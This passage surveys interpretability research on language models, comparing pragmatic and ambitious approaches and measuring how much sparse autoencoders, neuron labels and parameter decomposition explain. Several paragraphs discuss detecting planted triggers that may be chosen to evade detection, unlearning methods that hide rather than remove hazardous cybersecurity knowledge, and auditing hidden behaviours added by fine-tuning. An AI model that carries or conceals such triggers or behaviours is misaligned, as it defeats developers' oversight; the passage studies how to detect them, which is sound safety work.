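Some researchers respond by giving up the goal of a complete explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems and now measures progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being evaluated, a simple method that adjusts the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones.

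In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would be useful, provided other techniques fill the gaps. This is a reasonable target for concepts that come up often, since a method that misses one the first time will probably catch it later. But a trigger may appear only once, and whoever planted it may have chosen it to escape detection. The pragmatic case therefore depends heavily on the other techniques, such as checking the training data and monitoring what the model does.

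Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match their models more rigorously. To compare the two approaches, one group could plant triggers in several models, and others could search for them without knowing the phrases or the responses. If partial methods found nearly all the triggers, the case for reading every entry would be weaker, at least for the kinds of triggers tested.

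## How much of a model present methods explain

No one has explained a whole language model, even a small one, but several groups have measured how much of a model their methods explain. Their figures range from 0.04% to about 90%, largely because the groups measured shares of different things, such as neurons, weights, the variation in one layer's output, or the loss.

### Sparse autoencoders and their remainder

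For several years the most popular method was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's vector as closely as possible by adding up a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers then try to label the features.

The rebuilt vector is never exact. The features of the sparse autoencoders that Ye and colleagues tested accounted for 70% of the variance in the output of a middle MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The unexplained variance matters more than one might expect from these percentages. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features that other researchers built for GPT-4. When they replaced a single layer with its reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

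Rare concepts are especially likely to end up in the remainder, because training lowers the average error. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, and a missing concept adds an error of 1 whenever it appears. A feature for a concept that appears once in 1,000 tokens would lower the average error by 0.001, while a feature for a little-known library that appears once in 10 million tokens would lower it by 0.0000001. The feature for the common concept would still lower the average error more if each error about the library were a thousand times as large.

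A larger dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but it may also split a common concept into many narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, such a method could give every training example its own feature. The explanation would then be a lookup table even if the model was not.

The features are also not much easier to understand than neurons. Ye and colleagues' annotator, who didn't know where each item came from, saw no clear pattern in 35 of 50 autoencoder features and in 36 of 50 neurons. In the automatic test of descriptions, the features scored 0.78 and the neurons 0.71. The neurons' score rose to 0.77 when the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons at each position, so most of the features' advantage may come from being active less often.

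Some features may reflect the method more than the model. Ye and colleagues also examined a transcoder, a similar network that imitates a whole MLP layer. About 66% of its features had no close match among the layer's neurons, and only 3% had a very close one. The transcoder may have separated roles that the neurons mix together, or produced features that the layer doesn't use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

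### Going back to neurons

A layer's output is exactly the combined output of its neurons, so describing the layer in terms of neurons leaves none of its output out. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the scores for "are" and "is", then held all but the highest-ranked ones at their average activity.

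About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752, preserved nearly the whole gap. The result covers very little of the model, though it accounts for almost all of one narrow behaviour. Part of that behaviour is still unexplained, because the attention layers kept working normally during the test.

Arora and colleagues then traced how a version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect and sorted 23 whose descriptions made particular sense into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but the explanation leaves out the other 234. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons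 for a person to interpret easily.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. The estimate counts positive and negative activity separately, as if each neuron were two. It also allows for small, related offshoots of a job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

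Cammarata's figure of 90% seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, whose annotator saw no clear pattern in 72% of neurons. But they studied different models and applied different standards. The annotator judged each neuron from ten texts, while Cammarata used newer tools and followed some neurons as they changed during training. Cammarata also says the percentage depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing. Until someone applies both standards to the same neurons, 90% is only a rough estimate.

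*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels.

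*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also predicted strong activity well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. That figure applies to a single neuron, and errors in the descriptions of many neurons could add up.

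Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the expert neurons to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that they did this without changing an additional expert that is always in use. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

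The reply also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons needed to predict a single token.

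### Splitting the weights into parts

A neuron may not be the right unit, because training can spread one mechanism over many neurons or attention heads. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

Each part uᵢvᵢᵀ reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output, and Δ is what the parts leave out. The linear associative memory has the same form, but here too, that form alone isn't enough to make each part a table entry. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can look for mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

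The curvature edit ranked components by their average importance over a sample of text, whereas this method estimates which parts matter at each position. A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. Multiplying the part by any number between g and 1 should leave the model's predictions about the same. A part can therefore be removed fully or partly if its importance is 0, but must be left unchanged if its importance is 1.

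Removing all the unimportant parts together would be too easy a test, because errors can cancel. If one part raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. The adversarial part of the method therefore searches during training for the combination of removals that does the most damage and adjusts the parts to withstand it.

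Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, so the parts cover about 28 million weights, or 42% of the model. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 parts and ended up using 9,972. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one position.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
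|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts weakened at random, as far as their importance allows | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the parts that matter at each position gives a loss about 8% higher than the original model's. The original model reached that loss after 12% of its training, so the 8% figure may make coverage look better than it is. Models tend to learn frequent patterns first, so much of what is missing may be knowledge the model rarely needs, though the loss alone isn't enough to confirm this.

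Removing some parts marked as unimportant also changes the model's output, and a longer search finds more harmful removals. After 20 steps of searching, the model's text still made some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions had moved more than a third as far from the original as deleting every decomposed weight would move them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would necessarily be desirable.

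Most of the described parts look like reusable steps. In one attention layer, two parts together direct attention to recent tokens. Both matter on more than 96% of tokens and act through several attention heads at once. Another part responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Others connect verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", sometimes an unrelated one from a previous sentence.

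Predicting "her" in "The princess lost her crown" also requires the stored association that princesses are female. Bushnaq and colleagues found 150 parts that matter for this prediction. One responds to "princess", but also to women's names, other text about women, and some scientific writing. In the matching sentence about a prince, 95 of the 150 also appear at the same positions. If the model has a table entry for "princess", it consists largely of parts that are also used for other words.

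A less strict search found a much simpler explanation with only six parts. With just those six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. But when the researchers looked for other parts whose removal would hurt the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation can therefore reproduce an answer while leaving out most of the weights that affect it.

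These parts don't seem to be a table created by the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the method used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 each time, by a slightly different count. By contrast, the number of features transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

The method is less informative about rare facts. A part counts as used only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a part needed once in 10 million tokens wouldn't count. Each part also consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so it could hold many associations. Together, the 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they describe contain 28 million. A description of all the model's predictions may therefore be no shorter than the model, even though the description of any one prediction is much shorter.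 According to the argument from length, a model full of arbitrary facts would give this result, but so would an inefficient decomposition.

### Connections that only look like entries

Even with good labels for every unit, we couldn't read a table directly from the weights, because some connections between units are by-products of superposition. In the one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, each of 4,096 tokens has a direct connection to each of 4,096 possible next tokens. These 16.8 million connections all pass through a vector of 256 numbers and are determined by only about 2.1 million weights. Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and strengthening a useful one also changes others. Turner and colleagues call the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

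They measured each connection's effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The token's largest connection, from "IN" to "utions", raises the loss. It is also about a thousand times less effective than the token's most effective connections, because other paths through the model usually outweigh it. A list of stored associations based on the largest connections would therefore include one that the model never learned.

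Sorting by effectiveness moves this connection far down the list and raises the one from "IN" to "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", to second place. Some interference remains, however. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the ranking lowers misleading connections to Arabic script but leaves some harmful connections among the helpful ones.

Interference accounts for only some of the model's 331 million connections. In a sample of 7,765, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all connections (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. The model has only 2.9 million weights. A large store of rarely needed entries would make the last few percent of the benefit require most of the connections, but poorly chosen units could do the same.

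### Labelled neurons and unexplained facts

A researcher could correctly label every neuron in a lookup table without knowing any of its entries. The imaginary office network stored 10,000 four-digit extensions in 400,000 weights. Those weights could belong to 40 neurons, one for each digit in each of the four places. Each neuron would have 10,000 input weights, one per employee. The neuron for 7 in the third place would have a weight of 1 for the thousand or so employees whose extension has 7 as its third digit, and 0 for everyone else.

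Every neuron in this network has one function, which takes a few words to describe. The labels cover every neuron, but no one could use them to find Ann's extension, because they don't list which employees activate which neuron. That information is in the weights, where it is easy to read because each employee has a separate input. A language model represents names as overlapping vectors, so interference between them can look like a stored entry.

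A rough count gives the same result for a real model. A ten-word label holds at most about 100 bits, so labels for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would hold at most about 46 million bits. The 50 million facts assumed earlier for a model of similar size amount to 500 million bits, so even perfect labels could hold less than a tenth of them. Under the lowest earlier assumptions, 10 million facts of 5 bits each, the labels could hold nearly all the facts, but only if they held nothing else.

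The neuron that adds "John" is a small example of this. Its one-word output label doesn't mention password crackers or Gospels. The neurons behind the Dallas answer are similar. One responds to various places in Texas, and another promotes words ending in "un", which sounds similar to the end of "Austin". Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This helps someone trace a fact they already have in mind, but listing all of a model's facts would require knowing which subjects to ask about.

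Labels can still help find knowledge and behaviours that aren't readily visible in a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had added to a model through further training. That approach requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour was added, because it compares each neuron with its counterpart in that copy.
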